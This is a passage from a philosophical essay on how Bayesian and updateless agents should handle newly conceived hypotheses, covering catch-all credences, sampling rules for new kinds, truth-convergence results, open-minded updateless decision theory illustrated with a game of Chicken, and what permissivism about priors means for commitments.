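De Canson says that a person who is convinced her list is complete makes a logical mistake, because she takes a contingent proposition to be necessary. Orthodox Bayesians already have trouble with people who make logical mistakes, so de Canson doesn't count this as a new problem. But your original credences about Jan added up to 1, so either you had no catch-all or you gave it a credence of 0. The refinement view implies that you made a mistake but doesn't specify how to correct it.

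Suppose again that you had a catch-all for Jan with a credence of 3/15, or 0.2. If you keep your old credences, "leftist" can get at most 0.2, as before, but the catch-all doesn't determine how much "leftist" gets. You could give it 0.05 and leave 0.15 for whatever you still haven't thought of, or give it the whole 0.2.

This cap exists only because you kept your old credences. The refinement view describes how your agenda grows, and it doesn't require your credences to stay the same. If you decide that "leftist" deserves 0.25, you can coherently take the extra 0.05 from the three familiar categories. The catch-all becomes a limit only if we add Conservatism, which is open to the film example and the other counterexamples to fixed credences.

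The reserve can also run out. If you give "leftist" 0.1 and later think of greens, you can give them at most 0.1, and so on. The philosopher John Earman worried that each new theory would start with a smaller credence than the last, until new theories had almost no chance.

Evidence complicates the cap further, because you need to know how likely the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Suppose a liberal has a 0.8 chance of signing a certain petition, and a centrist or conservative has a 0.4 chance. You also have to assign a chance to someone who is none of these. If you choose 0.1, your credence in the catch-all falls from 0.2 to about 0.05 when you learn that Jan signed. If you choose 0.9, it rises to about 0.31. When you later think of leftists, you might realise that a leftist would almost certainly sign, but the most credence you could give "leftist" would still depend on the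 chance you guessed before you knew what a leftist was.

### The chance of a kind you have never met

You could base your credence in the catch-all on how often people's politics have surprised you before. Statisticians have studied this problem for species of animals. Schipper presents a rule, due to Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell, that generalizes De Morgan's. Suppose you have met T people, who belong to k different kinds, and n of them belong to a particular kind. Then

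chance that the next person is of a new kind = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

chance that she is of that particular kind = (n − α) / (T + θ).

θ reflects how much you expected new kinds from the start, and α reflects how much each new kind you meet leads you to expect more. α must be at least 0 and below 1, and θ must be greater than −α.

Zabell showed that this rule follows from some assumptions about symmetry and relevance. You can't have credences about kinds you haven't conceived of, but you can have credences about patterns, such as "the first two people will be of the same kind, and the third will be of a different kind". The symmetry assumption is that your credence in a pattern depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on the order in which you meet their members. So you give the pattern above the same credence as "the first will be of one kind, and the other two will both be of another".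 Zabell also assumes that you give every possible pattern some credence. The relevance assumptions are that the chance of meeting a known kind depends only on how many of that kind and how many people you have met, and that the chance of meeting a new kind depends only on how many kinds and how many people you have met.

If you have met three liberals, two centrists and seven conservatives, the rule gives these results:

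| θ | α | New kind | Liberal | Centrist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/13 | 3/13 | 2/13 | 7/13 |
| 4 | 0 | 4/16 | 3/16 | 2/16 | 7/16 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 5/26 | 5/26 | 3/26 | 13/26 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 11/32 | 5/32 | 3/32 | 13/32 |

The first row is De Morgan's rule. When α is 0, the number of surprises you have had doesn't affect the chance of another. If you had met twelve people with twelve different political views, De Morgan's rule would give a 1/13 chance that the next person's view is new, the same as if all twelve had been conservatives. With α at 1/2 and θ at 1, the chance would be 7/13 if all twelve views were different and 3/26 if all twelve people were conservatives, which seems more sensible.

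The assumptions don't fix α and θ. Schipper shows how to work them out from a person's bets. Suppose α is 0, you have met one person, and someone offers you a ticket that pays £1 if the next person is of a different kind. If the ticket is worth 50p to you, θ is 1, and if it is worth 80p, θ is 4 (assuming you don't mind risk). Both valuations are equally rational by these assumptions, so the rule is as permissive about θ as subjective Bayesians are about priors.

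You haven't met a leftist, so the rule doesn't quite fit Jan's case. But if you regard Jan as the next person in the sequence, you can use the chance of a new kind as your credence in the catch-all. Under De Morgan's rule this is 1/13, which you then divide between "leftist" and everything you still haven't thought of. So you can use your record of past surprises to decide how much credence to reserve, but not how much of it to give "leftist".

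Like De Morgan's rule, the general one keeps the ratios between known kinds fixed when you meet a new one. Theo Kuipers proposed a rule in 1973 that changes them. On his rule, the chances of two known kinds with n and m members are in the ratio

(n + λ/k) / (m + λ/k),

where λ is a positive number that you choose. If λ is 3, your credences in "liberal" and "centrist" are in the ratio 4 to 3 while you know of three kinds, and 15 to 11 once you have met a fourth. The more common kind gains slightly each time you discover a new one. Kuipers's rule violates the symmetry assumption, and Schipper suggests that he may not have been thinking of repeated sampling under similar conditions.

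All these rules deal with how often new kinds appear, not with what they are like. Schipper points out that in his model a discovery never overturns your earlier beliefs, since those beliefs were only about whether something new would turn up. So the rules don't help with the film or the surprise party, where the content of the new idea changes your old credences.

### Converging on the truth

We could also judge a way of handling new hypotheses by its long-run results. Bayesians often respond to the charge that priors are arbitrary by saying that priors matter less as evidence comes in. For example, if you are predicting the tosses of a coin and start with a credence above 0 in the true hypothesis about it, then with probability 1 your predictions "merge" with the truth, meaning that your credences about the next toss converge to the true chances.

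Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, ask whether this guarantee survives if you add hypotheses using the methods that Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed. If you add only finitely many hypotheses and the true one is among them, the guarantee holds, because after the last addition you are an ordinary Bayesian. It can fail if you keep adding hypotheses forever.

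In the simplest of these methods, you give each new hypothesis any credence you like and reduce the others in proportion. Suppose a coin has a 9/10 chance of landing heads, and the true hypothesis is already among those you are considering. Every so often, someone proposes a new hypothesis on which the next toss is certain to land tails, and you give it a credence of 1/5. Each time, your credence in tails on the next toss is at least 1/5, when it should be 1/10. If you keep doing this forever, which the method allows, your predictions never settle on the true chances.

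In a stricter method, you take the new hypothesis's prior from a catch-all with a limited credence, then condition that prior on all the data so far. This stops you from repeatedly assigning large priors, but Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the method can still fail. Suppose the coin is fair and 20 tosses have produced some sequence of heads and tails. The fair-coin hypothesis gave this sequence a chance of about one in a million. Now someone proposes a hypothesis on which exactly this sequence was certain and the next toss has a 9/10 chance of landing heads. Even if this hypothesis has a prior of only one in a thousand, conditioning on the 20 tosses raises its credence to about 99.9%, so your credence in heads on the next toss jumps to about 9/10.

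The same thing can happen again with another tailor-made hypothesis. You may have to halve the prior each time, but the probability of the data on the fair-coin hypothesis also halves with every toss. In the simplest version of the example, the wait before each new hypothesis needs to be only one toss longer than the previous wait. The danger here is that new theories end up with too much credence, whereas Earman worried that they would start with too little.

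The problem is that the new hypothesis gets full credit for "predicting" data that its author had already seen. Someone can always make a hypothesis fit past data perfectly, and with enough data a perfect fit makes up for any prior, however small. Pettigrew's permissive responses have the same problem. Tailor-made hypotheses can mislead you if you spread your ur-prior evenly again whenever you think of a new hypothesis and then condition it on all your evidence.

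Sterkenburg and de Heide borrow their repair from the theory of online learning. You treat the new hypothesis as if it had given the past data the same probability that your own predictions gave them. It then enters with a credence equal to its prior, and gains or loses credence only through its later predictions. You still draw its prior from a limited reserve, which you can think of as a catch-all. They prove that this "forward-looking" method restores a form of the guarantee. If someone formulates the true hypothesis, then with probability 1 your credences about the next outcome converge on the true chances, even if false hypotheses keep arriving forever. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the same holds for predictions about the whole future.

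The food inspector's case shows a drawback of this repair. If she first considers contamination after five positive strips and gives it a credence of one in a thousand, the forward-looking method keeps it there, whereas the usual calculation raises it to about 86%. Under the forward-looking method, she would need five more positives to reach about 76%. Requiring more tests makes sense if someone invented the hypothesis to fit the results. But the contamination hypothesis is simple, and it would have predicted the positives no matter when she thought of it. The method treats it the same way as a hypothesis that merely lists the data, so under this method old evidence can't support a new theory.

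Requiring convergence also puts little constraint on any single change in your credences. It gives you a reason not to give "leftist" a credence of 0, but you can change the ratios between your old credences any finite number of times and still be guaranteed to converge, as long as your credence in the truth stays above 0. Keeping the ratios doesn't guarantee convergence, since Wenmackers and Romeijn's methods preserve the ratios between the old hypotheses' priors and can still fail to converge.

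## How a reconstructed prior sets an updateless agent's commitments

An updateless agent follows whichever plan looks best from its prior. So when it thinks of a new hypothesis, it needs to know what credence it should have given that hypothesis at the start, as well as what credence to give it now. It also has to decide whether a plan it chose without the hypothesis still binds it.

### Plans judged from the start

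Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains the idea with a bet that decision theorists call counterfactual mugging. Someone who can predict your choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $100. If it lands tails, she gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid had it landed heads. The coin lands heads. Paying now gains you nothing, so an agent who re-optimizes after seeing the coin refuses. But before the toss, a plan to pay was worth

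1/2 × $1,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $450,

and a plan to refuse was worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays.

Updateless agents can still use what they observe. A plan can be "take an umbrella if it is cloudy", and an agent following that plan will look at the sky before deciding. But the observation doesn't change how much weight the agent gives each possible outcome when it compares plans.

Those weights come from the prior, which covers only the possibilities the agent had thought of. As in Jan's case, conditionalization can't extend the prior to a new possibility. Even where it applies, it gives credences that reflect the evidence, which an updateless agent avoids using to judge plans. The agent needs a reconstructed prior, the one it now judges it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. Pettigrew uses a similar idea to describe when people give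 up their old credences, but for an updateless agent the reconstructed prior determines what to do.

### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) distinguish two ways of being updateless when awareness grows. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent, a name they take from Wenmackers and Romeijn, revises its prior to cover the new possibility and then does what it should have committed to at the outset.

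The closed-minded agent's earlier and later selves never work against each other. But if its prior left out something important, it may be stuck with a terrible plan. Sometimes it can't follow the plan at all, as when you commit to a move in a board game and then discover a rule that forbids it. Macé and colleagues suggest that in such cases a closed-minded agent could become open-minded, or switch to the permitted plan closest to the old one.

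They define the open-minded agent in terms of "time 0", the moment from whose point of view the agent decided to be updateless. Whenever its awareness grows, the agent replaces its prior with the one it now judges it should have had at time 0 over the possibilities it now knows of. Then it follows the plan that is best by that prior, among the plans that fit what it has already done. They call this version ex-ante optimal, meaning best from the standpoint of time 0.

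The definition doesn't specify which prior the agent "should have" had. Macé and colleagues treat a theory of priors as an input to their account, and mention indifference and a preference for simple or natural hypotheses as candidates. They are inclined to think the agent should have principles that produce a prior for any set of possibilities, and that these principles could change as the agent reflects. They also consider Reverse Bayesianism, but they accept the counterexamples to it, and it wouldn't determine the credence of the new hypothesis, which their main example depends on entirely.

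### Alice and the predictor

The example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice moves after a predictor, who knows in advance what she plans to do if he swerves and what she plans to do if he dares (keeps going). He chooses whichever move is better for him given her plan. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. If both swerve, she gets something between −1 and 0. His payoffs mirror hers.

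| Alice's plan if he swerves | Alice's plan if he dares | What he does | What Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | Swerves | 0 |
| Dare | Swerve | Dares | −1 |
| Swerve | Dare | Swerves | between −1 and 0 |
| Swerve | Swerve | Dares | −1 |

Her best plan is to dare no matter what he does. Carrying out that plan would be foolish if he had already dared, but he won't dare, because he knows she would carry it out.

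Now add a second type of predictor, who dares whatever Alice's plan is. Macé and colleagues call him crazy, though he needn't be irrational. He may have committed himself because of some idea of fairness that Alice has never considered, or he may simply have predicted her wrongly. Suppose Alice knows about both types from the start, and her prior credence that she faces the crazy one is p. If she plans to dare whatever happens, the normal predictor swerves and the crazy one crashes into her, so the plan is worth

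(1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p.

If she plans to swerve when he dares, both types dare, and she gets −1 for certain. So she should plan to swerve if p is above 1/10 and to dare if it is below.

She has to use her prior even after she has seen him dare. If p is 1/20, the daring plan is worth −0.5. If she re-optimized after he dared, she would compare crashing at −10 with swerving at −1, whichever type of predictor he was, so she would swerve however small p was. The normal predictor would foresee this and dare, and she would get −1 every time.

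### When the crazy predictor is a new idea

Now suppose that Alice has thought only of the normal predictor. She plans to dare whatever happens, and she is certain that he will swerve. He dares, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. (She might also wonder whether her eyes had deceived her, but the example sets that aside.)

If Alice is closed-minded, she dares anyway, and if her opponent is crazy, they crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what credence she should have given to the crazy type at time 0. A principle of indifference gives 1/2, which makes daring worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues offer this only as a simple illustration. They think it slightly more realistic for her to consider what evolutionary processes might have shaped the people she bargains with, and how often those processes produce someone who always dares. If this gave her 1/20, she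 would dare.

She uses the predictor's dare to add the hypothesis that he is crazy to her list, but not to decide how much weight it gets. Her reconstructed p is therefore not her credence that he is crazy given that he has just dared.

Alice could have protected herself a little by keeping a catch-all for types of predictor she hadn't thought of. If she had expected some of them to crash into her, she might never have planned to dare. But once she thinks of the crazy type in particular, she still has to choose whether to judge her plan by the old prior or a new one.

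### Exploiting an open mind

An open-minded Alice can be exploited if her reconstructed p would be above 1/10, since she would then swerve once she thought of the crazy type. A normal predictor who knows this will dare, because daring makes her think of the crazy type and swerve. He gets 0 instead of −1, and she gets −1 instead of 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable when two things can happen together. The adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new. And against that adversary, the plan the agent then prefers does worse than its earlier plan would have done, with both judged from the agent's new point of view. Alice meets both conditions when p is above 1/10:

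| Alice's plan when he dares | Against the normal type | Against the crazy type | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She would do better to dare if she were sure she faced the normal predictor, but by her reconstructed prior she does better to swerve. When p is below 1/10, daring is better by that prior too.

One could instead make unexploitability the priority. Macé and colleagues define a second open-minded agent that revises its plan in the same way unless this would make it exploitable, in which case it accepts only the plans it found acceptable before its awareness grew. In Chicken, this agent always dares. The table shows what each kind of agent can expect by Alice's reconstructed prior (my calculation):

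| Agent | p = 1/20 | p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-optimizes after each observation | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded | −0.5 | −5 |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | −0.5 | −5 |
| Open-minded, ex-ante optimal | −0.5 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal agent because they think the unexploitable one gives too much weight to a single kind of loss. If Alice endorses her new prior and wants the plan that is best by it, she has to accept that some adversaries will exploit her. This isn't really due to unawareness, because if she had known about crazy predictors all along and had the same p, she would have planned to swerve, and the normal predictor would have dared then too.

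I find this convincing once p is fixed, but the adversary may also gain from how Alice fixes it. Suppose she divides her credence evenly among the types of predictor she can think of, and all of them except the crazy one respond to her plan as the normal one does. The crazy type then gets more than 1/10 unless she can think of at least ten types. An adversary who knows this rule can make her swerve by introducing a hypothesis that deserves almost no credence. A better theory of priors would make this harder, so how much Alice loses by keeping an open mind depends on how she sets her prior, which Macé and colleagues leave open.

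### Commitments made too early

Macé and colleagues wrote about this because they worry about advanced AI systems. In the game of Chicken, the driver who first throws out the steering wheel wins, so each driver has a reason to commit before thinking for long. Early AI systems with human-level general abilities might face the same pressure, and might become updateless while still unaware of important possibilities, such as what the other side regards as fair. A closed-minded system would be bound by a plan based on a poor prior, while an open-minded one could commit early and still correct its plan when it thought of what it had missed.

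Such an agent might still choose to become closed-minded, and Macé and colleagues list three reasons why. Open-mindedness may take more computation. The agent may expect its later reflections to lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Others may also treat it differently if it is closed-minded, for example because they can simulate a fixed plan more easily, which makes the plan a more effective threat.

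Soto doubts that open-mindedness removes the underlying difficulty. An agent whose actions depend more on what it learns can respond better to its circumstances, but it is also easier for others to steer by controlling what it learns. On Soto's view, open-minded agents only choose the partial commitments that look good from their current prior, and agents with different priors will choose differently. If two agents each think the other is likely to give way, both may commit to being aggressive.

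A commenter on Soto's essay replies that the theory can handle cases where open-mindedness is dangerous. If the agent knows of a specific way others would punish it for staying open-minded, and gives that enough credence, the ex-ante optimal plan may be to stop being open-minded. If it knows of none, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good. This shows the theory is consistent, but the agent may still find out about the danger too late.

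### Demski's defence

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) argues for open-mindedness from a different starting point. Demski objects that an agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) can fail to learn even when its prior already covers every relevant possibility.

In one of Demski's examples, the mugger asks you for $100 every week, always citing the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, she would have paid you $10,000 each week. Under your prior, a plan to pay is worth $4,950 a week, and seeing how the coin landed doesn't change that, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish paying by the hundredth week, though some commenters were happy to continue.

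Demski expected another example to be more persuasive. Suppose your prior gives credence 1/2 to living in Lizard World and 1/2 to living on Earth. The lizards reward you if your plan, including what you would do on Earth, is the one that an agent who updates would follow. Say the reward is worth $6,000 and you will face the $10,000 mugging once if you are on Earth (the figures are mine). Paying is worth $4,950 in expectation on Earth, so $2,475 under your prior, while refusing is worth $6,000 in Lizard World, so $3,000 under your prior. So you refuse, even after decades of evidence that you are on Earth.

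Philosophers who say that an updateless agent will pay the mugger assume that its prior fits the problem as described. But Demski points out that a real agent would have to learn what problem it faced, starting from a broad prior that would include many strange worlds like the lizards'. An agent that never abandons that prior may always act for the sake of worlds it has strong reason to disbelieve in.

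Demski describes an alternative principle called Eventual Learning. At each time, you are updateless relative to the beliefs you would have had after updating on your evidence up to some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward without limit. You would pay the weekly mugger for a while and then stop. If she tossed a new coin each week, you could go on paying, as long as the earlier time lagged far enough behind. Demski doesn't endorse this as a norm, but uses it to show what an agent gives up by never updating.

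Demski's essay considers the objection that you must trust your own prior because you expect your own beliefs to serve you better than any others. The accuracy arguments for keeping old credences relied on the same property. Demski replies that this expectation holds only for alternatives you can write down in full. You can coherently think that a better-informed person's beliefs, or your own later beliefs, are more accurate than your current ones, as long as you don't know exactly what they are. An agent that hasn't yet thought of a hypothesis doesn't know exactly what prior it would have had if it had thought of it, so it can coherently think that prior is more accurate than its own.

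The opponent then answers that if a powerful AI system already has the right goals, we should give it our own prior. Demski points out that we don't know exactly what our own prior is. Suppose we had narrowed it down to two candidates, and a system acting on a mixture of them would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the right one. We would want the system to find out which was right and then act on that one, not keep weighing both forever. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior to endorse. So we should revise our prior as we learn more about that, even if we are updateless about ordinary facts such as how a coin landed.

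In a comment on the essay, one of the original proposal's authors says their version revises the prior only when the agent becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on the principles for setting priors. Demski would also let the prior change as the agent learns which prior is correct, but doesn't say exactly how to distinguish this learning from the evidence an updateless agent should set aside. The defence also requires some priors to be more correct than others in a sense that goes beyond accuracy, which is hard to combine with the view that several are permissible.

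### Replies and a bargaining version

One commenter on Demski's essay objected that a reasonable prior would give the lizards almost no credence. Another said that for every world that rewards updating there may be another that punishes it, so that they cancel out. Demski admitted overstating the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel. With a broad prior that nobody had designed to avoid the problem, an updateless agent's choices would still often depend more on imaginary worlds than on the one it was in.

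A third commenter argued that nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe. Someone might punish you for learning which prior you endorse, just as a mugger can punish you for learning how a coin landed. Demski answered that you could accept some of the mugger's offers and refuse others, which would give you part of the benefit of being updateless without giving up too much in any one world. The commenter replied that you still have to decide whether to accept each particular offer.

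The commenter cousin_it argued that ordinary updateless agents can already learn what they need to. Suppose one envelope holds $100, opening the other costs you $10,000, and a long calculation would show which is which. An updateless agent will plan to do the calculation and open the right envelope. *Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) accepts this for some cases but not others, and illustrates the difference with an AI system that thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows. If they value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. If they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90. The system can easily find out which they value.

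| Plan | Each value counts only in the world where people hold it | Each value counts in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Find out, then make what people value | 95 | 95 |

In the middle column, the best plan is to learn. In the last column, people who value puppies would also want puppies in the world where people value rainbows, and people who value rainbows would also want rainbows in the world where people value puppies. The best plan under the system's prior is then to make rainbows everywhere, even when it can see that people want puppies.

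To avoid this, Demski treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the system does what an agent who updates would do. Otherwise, it chooses the plan that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. In the last column of the table, neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, so the system finds out what people value and makes that. The system is still updateless, since its plan is the best one by some prior, but that "fair" prior comes out of the bargaining and needn't match the system's actual credences.

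A commenter objected that making rainbows everywhere is correct if both hypotheses really do give equal weight to both worlds. Demski agrees if the even split describes what people want, but not if it describes uncertainty about what they want. In the second case, the best outcome would be to maximize their true values, and the bargaining plan comes close to this if the system learns well. Demski also concedes that the method fails when two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences, since neither can then gain and the product is always zero.

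Alice's case reveals another drawback (this application is mine). Her two hypotheses are that the predictor is normal and that he is crazy. If she updates, she swerves whenever he dares and gets −1 either way. Compared with that, committing to dare would gain her 1 if he is normal and lose her 9 if he is crazy, so the loss under the "crazy" hypothesis would rule the commitment out. This doesn't depend on p, so she would swerve even if p were one in a million, and every normal predictor would dare. She could keep her commitment only if something else made up for that loss, such as a choice in another decision that favored the "crazy" hypothesis.

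## What happens to commitments when several priors are permissible

Let p be Alice's reconstructed credence in the crazy predictor. She should commit to daring if p is below 1/10, and plan to swerve when he dares if p is above 1/10. Macé and colleagues leave the value of p to a theory of priors. If permissivism is true of awareness growth, even a perfect theory of priors might give only a range of values for p.

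### A range that crosses the threshold

Suppose every p from 1/20 to 1/2 is permissible. Two Alices with the same evidence and payoffs could adopt credences at opposite ends of this range. One commits to daring, and the other plans to swerve when her opponent dares. Each thinks the other has chosen the worse plan, but neither has reasoned badly.

Reverse Bayesianism doesn't help, because Alice started with only one hypothesis. She has no ratio to preserve, so any p below 1 satisfies the rule.

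All the permissible priors support the same choice if they lie on the same side of the threshold, which is the loss from swerving divided by the loss from crashing. Suppose swerving loses 1. If crashing lost 100, the threshold would be 1/100, and Alice should swerve on every prior in the range. If crashing lost only 1.5, the threshold would be 2/3, and she should dare on every prior in the range. Permissivism about her prior makes opposite commitments rational only when the threshold falls inside the range.

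Evidence can sometimes lead the two Alices to the same plan, because an updateless plan can depend on evidence. Suppose both see a record of the predictor's past games, and a normal predictor is twenty times as likely as a crazy one to have such a record. The Alice who started at 1/2 weights each type by her prior credence in it times the chance of this record, so she gives "normal" twenty times the weight of "crazy". By my calculation, the best plan for both Alices is then to dare on seeing this record. This works because the record doesn't depend on their plans, whereas the predictor's dare does, since a normal predictor dares only if he expects Alice to swerve. So the disagreement lasts when independent evidence is scarce, as it often is for a hypothesis that someone has just thought of.

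### A game with three types

Reverse Bayesianism constrains Alice's credences more if she starts with two hypotheses. In my own version of Chicken, she at first thinks the predictor is either normal or soft, and gives each type credence 1/2. A soft predictor swerves whatever her plan is. She loses nothing by daring against either type, so she plans to dare. Then the predictor dares, and she thinks of the crazy type.

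She will certainly dare if he swerves, so she only has to decide what to do if he dares:

| Alice's plan if he dares | Against normal | Against soft | Against crazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Daring is therefore worth −10 times her credence in "crazy", and swerving costs her 1 if he is normal or crazy. Here are two priors she might reconstruct, both with credence 0.06 in the new hypothesis:

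| Normal | Soft | Crazy | Value of daring | Value of swerving | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | −0.60 | −0.53 | Swerve |
| 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.06 | −0.60 | −0.68 | Dare |

The first prior keeps the old ratio of 1 to 1 between "normal" and "soft", and the second changes it to about 2 to 1. In this game, once she has given "crazy" a credence of 0.06, the ratio rule requires her to swerve.

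Her credence in "soft" makes a difference because any credence she gives to it is credence she can't give to "normal". A soft predictor would not have dared, and both plans get 0 against him, so daring is better if "normal" is more than nine times as likely as "crazy". In the first prior, "normal" is just under eight times as likely as "crazy", and in the second it is just over ten times as likely.

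Alice could have a reason to change the ratio. Once she thinks of the crazy type, she might notice that soft and crazy predictors both ignore her plan. If she concludes that such predictors are rarer than she had assumed, she will lower her credence in "soft". This resembles the film example, in which a new distinction lets someone use what she already knew. Alice could also arrive at the second prior without any reason, which Pettigrew would allow if her old prior had lost its authority.

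Even if she keeps the ratio, her commitment isn't settled, because she can still choose her credence in "crazy". If she divides the rest evenly, she dares when that credence is below 1/19, or about 0.053, and swerves when it is above. At 0.05, daring is worth −0.50 and swerving −0.525, so she dares, while at 0.06 she swerves. Few people could justify choosing one of these numbers over the other. The two plans have nearly equal expected value here, but their outcomes can be very different, because daring ends in a crash if he is crazy.

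### Choosing the prior that suits

Alice reconstructs her prior after the predictor has dared, when she would like to swerve. If p = 1/2 is permissible, she can adopt it, swerve, and say that she is following the plan she should have chosen at the start. Macé and colleagues define an open-minded agent's prior as the one it should have had, but if several priors are permissible, that definition doesn't exclude any of them. If Alice always chooses her prior this way, she behaves exactly like an agent who re-optimizes after each observation, and does just as badly against normal predictors. If she were angry and wanted to dare, she could adopt p = 1/20 instead.

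How easily someone can excuse breaking a commitment depends on the payoffs. In the counterfactual mugging, the plan to pay was worth $450. After the coin lands heads, it occurs to you that the mugger may be a fraud who would never have paid you. If she is, the plan was worth −$50. Paying is therefore still the better plan unless your reconstructed credence in fraud is above 9/10 (my calculation). Few people could honestly claim that they should have started out so suspicious, whereas Alice's reconstructed credence only needs to be above 1/10.

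A teacher marking essays has a similar freedom. Several marking schemes would be fair, but it would be unfair to choose one after seeing which gives her favourite pupil the top mark. Each scheme is still permissible, and the fault is in how she chose.

Pettigrew's account of authority makes it harder to say what is wrong with Alice's behaviour. Suppose her old prior lost its authority when she thought of the crazy type, and she replaced it with one in which p is 1/20. She now plans to dare. On Pettigrew's account, a considerable shock, such as a car coming towards her, can end the new prior's authority too. He describes this loss as something that happens to people, so she can't discard a prior by choice. But no norm forbids the loss when it happens, and the predictor can make it more likely by driving at her.

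Pettigrew defends flip-flopping on the grounds that by the time you switch, you can no longer change your earlier credence. An updateless Alice can't use this defence, because she evaluates her plans as of the start, when she could still have chosen a single credence that was sure to be more accurate overall. So if she cares about accuracy, once she knows about the crazy type she has a reason to settle on one value of p, and an ordinary agent doesn't. I think this is a good argument against changing p repeatedly, but it doesn't determine which value she should settle on.

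Changing p can leave her worse off in other ways. Suppose that before the game, with p at 1/20, she pays 0.2 to have her steering locked so that she can't swerve. This seems a good deal, since she values daring at −0.5 and swerving at −1. Then p moves to 1/2, and she pays 0.3 to have it unlocked. She is 0.5 worse off than if she had left the steering alone, whichever type of predictor she faces.

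Bayesians usually take losses like this to show that a person's credences should cohere over time. David Christensen objected that groups also lose when their members' credences don't cohere, yet nothing generally requires one person's credences to cohere with another's. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree that there is no general rational pressure to cohere over time, but argue that there is in particular cases. Commitments seem to me a good candidate, because Alice's plan deters the predictor only if she will still be acting on the same prior when he drives at her.

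### Forecasting a permissive agent

If Alice's evidence and principles allowed only one value of p, a normal predictor could work out what she would do from those alone. If they allow a range, he also has to know which value she will choose. How this affects her depends on what he can find out and what he does when he is unsure.

If he can predict her choice, the game is the same as before, and he dares whenever she will choose a p above 1/10. If he can't, he might weigh the odds. His payoffs mirror hers, so he expects to lose 10 times the chance that she dares if he dares, and 1 if he swerves. He will swerve if he thinks there is more than a 1/10 chance that she will choose a low p and dare, so being hard to predict could protect her.

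Alice's choice of prior then works like a mixed act, in which a person lets a chance device decide what she does. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) warns about relying on mixed acts. They help against an excellent predictor only if the predictor can't foresee the device's outcome, and people generally don't have such devices. If Alice chooses her prior according to her mood, she is protected only against predictors who can't read moods.

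A third kind of predictor acts on his best guess and is sometimes wrong. If he dares because he wrongly expects Alice to swerve, he counts as crazy. So if her freedom to choose a prior makes her choice hard to forecast, she will meet more crazy predictors, and her reconstructed p should be higher. Suppose that when she plans to dare, predictors who would otherwise be normal guess wrong 15% of the time. Daring is then worth −1.5 even if nobody dares on principle, so she should swerve, and the low p she was free to choose is no longer reasonable.

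This assumes she sets p honestly. But if a credence below 1/10 in "crazy" is permissible, she may want to choose it because it keeps her from being exploited. She would then lose 10 if he turns out to be crazy.

To decide whether that loss is worth accepting, she needs to know how likely he is to be crazy, which is the credence she was trying to choose. Adopting 1/20 rather than 1/2 has an expected gain of 0.5 if calculated with p = 1/20, but an expected loss of 4 if calculated with p = 1/2. Each prior therefore supports its own adoption, as in the accuracy arguments. The strategic argument seems to favour the low credence only if she ignores the crazy predictors. She can also commit to daring without changing her beliefs, whereas adopting 1/20 may lead her to buy too little car insurance.

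In a discussion of the open-minded proposal, a critic worried that agents could steer each other's reconstructed priors by acting in ways the others had never considered. A defender answered that this only encourages others to make you aware of things you would have wanted to know about from the start. That seems right when there is only one prior to reconstruct. When there are several, the predictor who dares makes Alice aware of the crazy type, which she would have welcomed, but he also makes her choose p while a car is coming at her, which she would not have wanted.

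### What she would have believed

Facts about Alice may narrow the range of priors. Macé and colleagues ask what prior she should have had, and a permissivist may answer that several would have been fine. Pettigrew, describing how people give up old credences, refers instead to the prior they would have had, and there may be only one such prior.

Meacham offers a theory that can use this idea. It responds to cases in which people do badly because they can't bind themselves, that is, irrevocably commit to a future course of action. Under "cohesive decision theory", you consider complete strategies, which specify an act for every decision you might face. You find the strategy with the highest expected utility by your initial credences and do what it says in the decision you now face. So you do what you would have bound yourself to do, without needing an earlier plan or unusual willpower.

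A second version allows for uncertainty about what your initial credences were. It also uses your current utilities instead of your initial ones. If cr(cᵢ) is your current credence that your initial credence function was cᵢ, then

value of a strategy = Σᵢ cr(cᵢ) × (expected utility of the strategy by cᵢ).

Suppose Alice averages the priors she might have started with, weighting each by her credence that she would have started with it. In the three-type game, if she is unsure between the first and second priors in the table, then by my calculation she should dare if her credence that she would have started with the second is above 7/15. In the two-type game, if she thinks she was equally likely to have started with p at 1/20 or at 1/2, the average is 0.275. Daring is then worth −2.75, so she should swerve.

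This averaging makes sense if Alice is unsure what she would have believed. It makes less sense if she knows that both priors are permissible and is asking which one to use, because there is then no fact for the weights to measure. She could instead drop the weights and choose the plan whose worst value over all the permissible priors is highest. With p anywhere from 1/20 to 1/2, daring could be worth as little as −5 and swerving is always worth −1, so she would swerve. But she would swerve whenever the range reached above 1/10, and normal predictors would take advantage of this.

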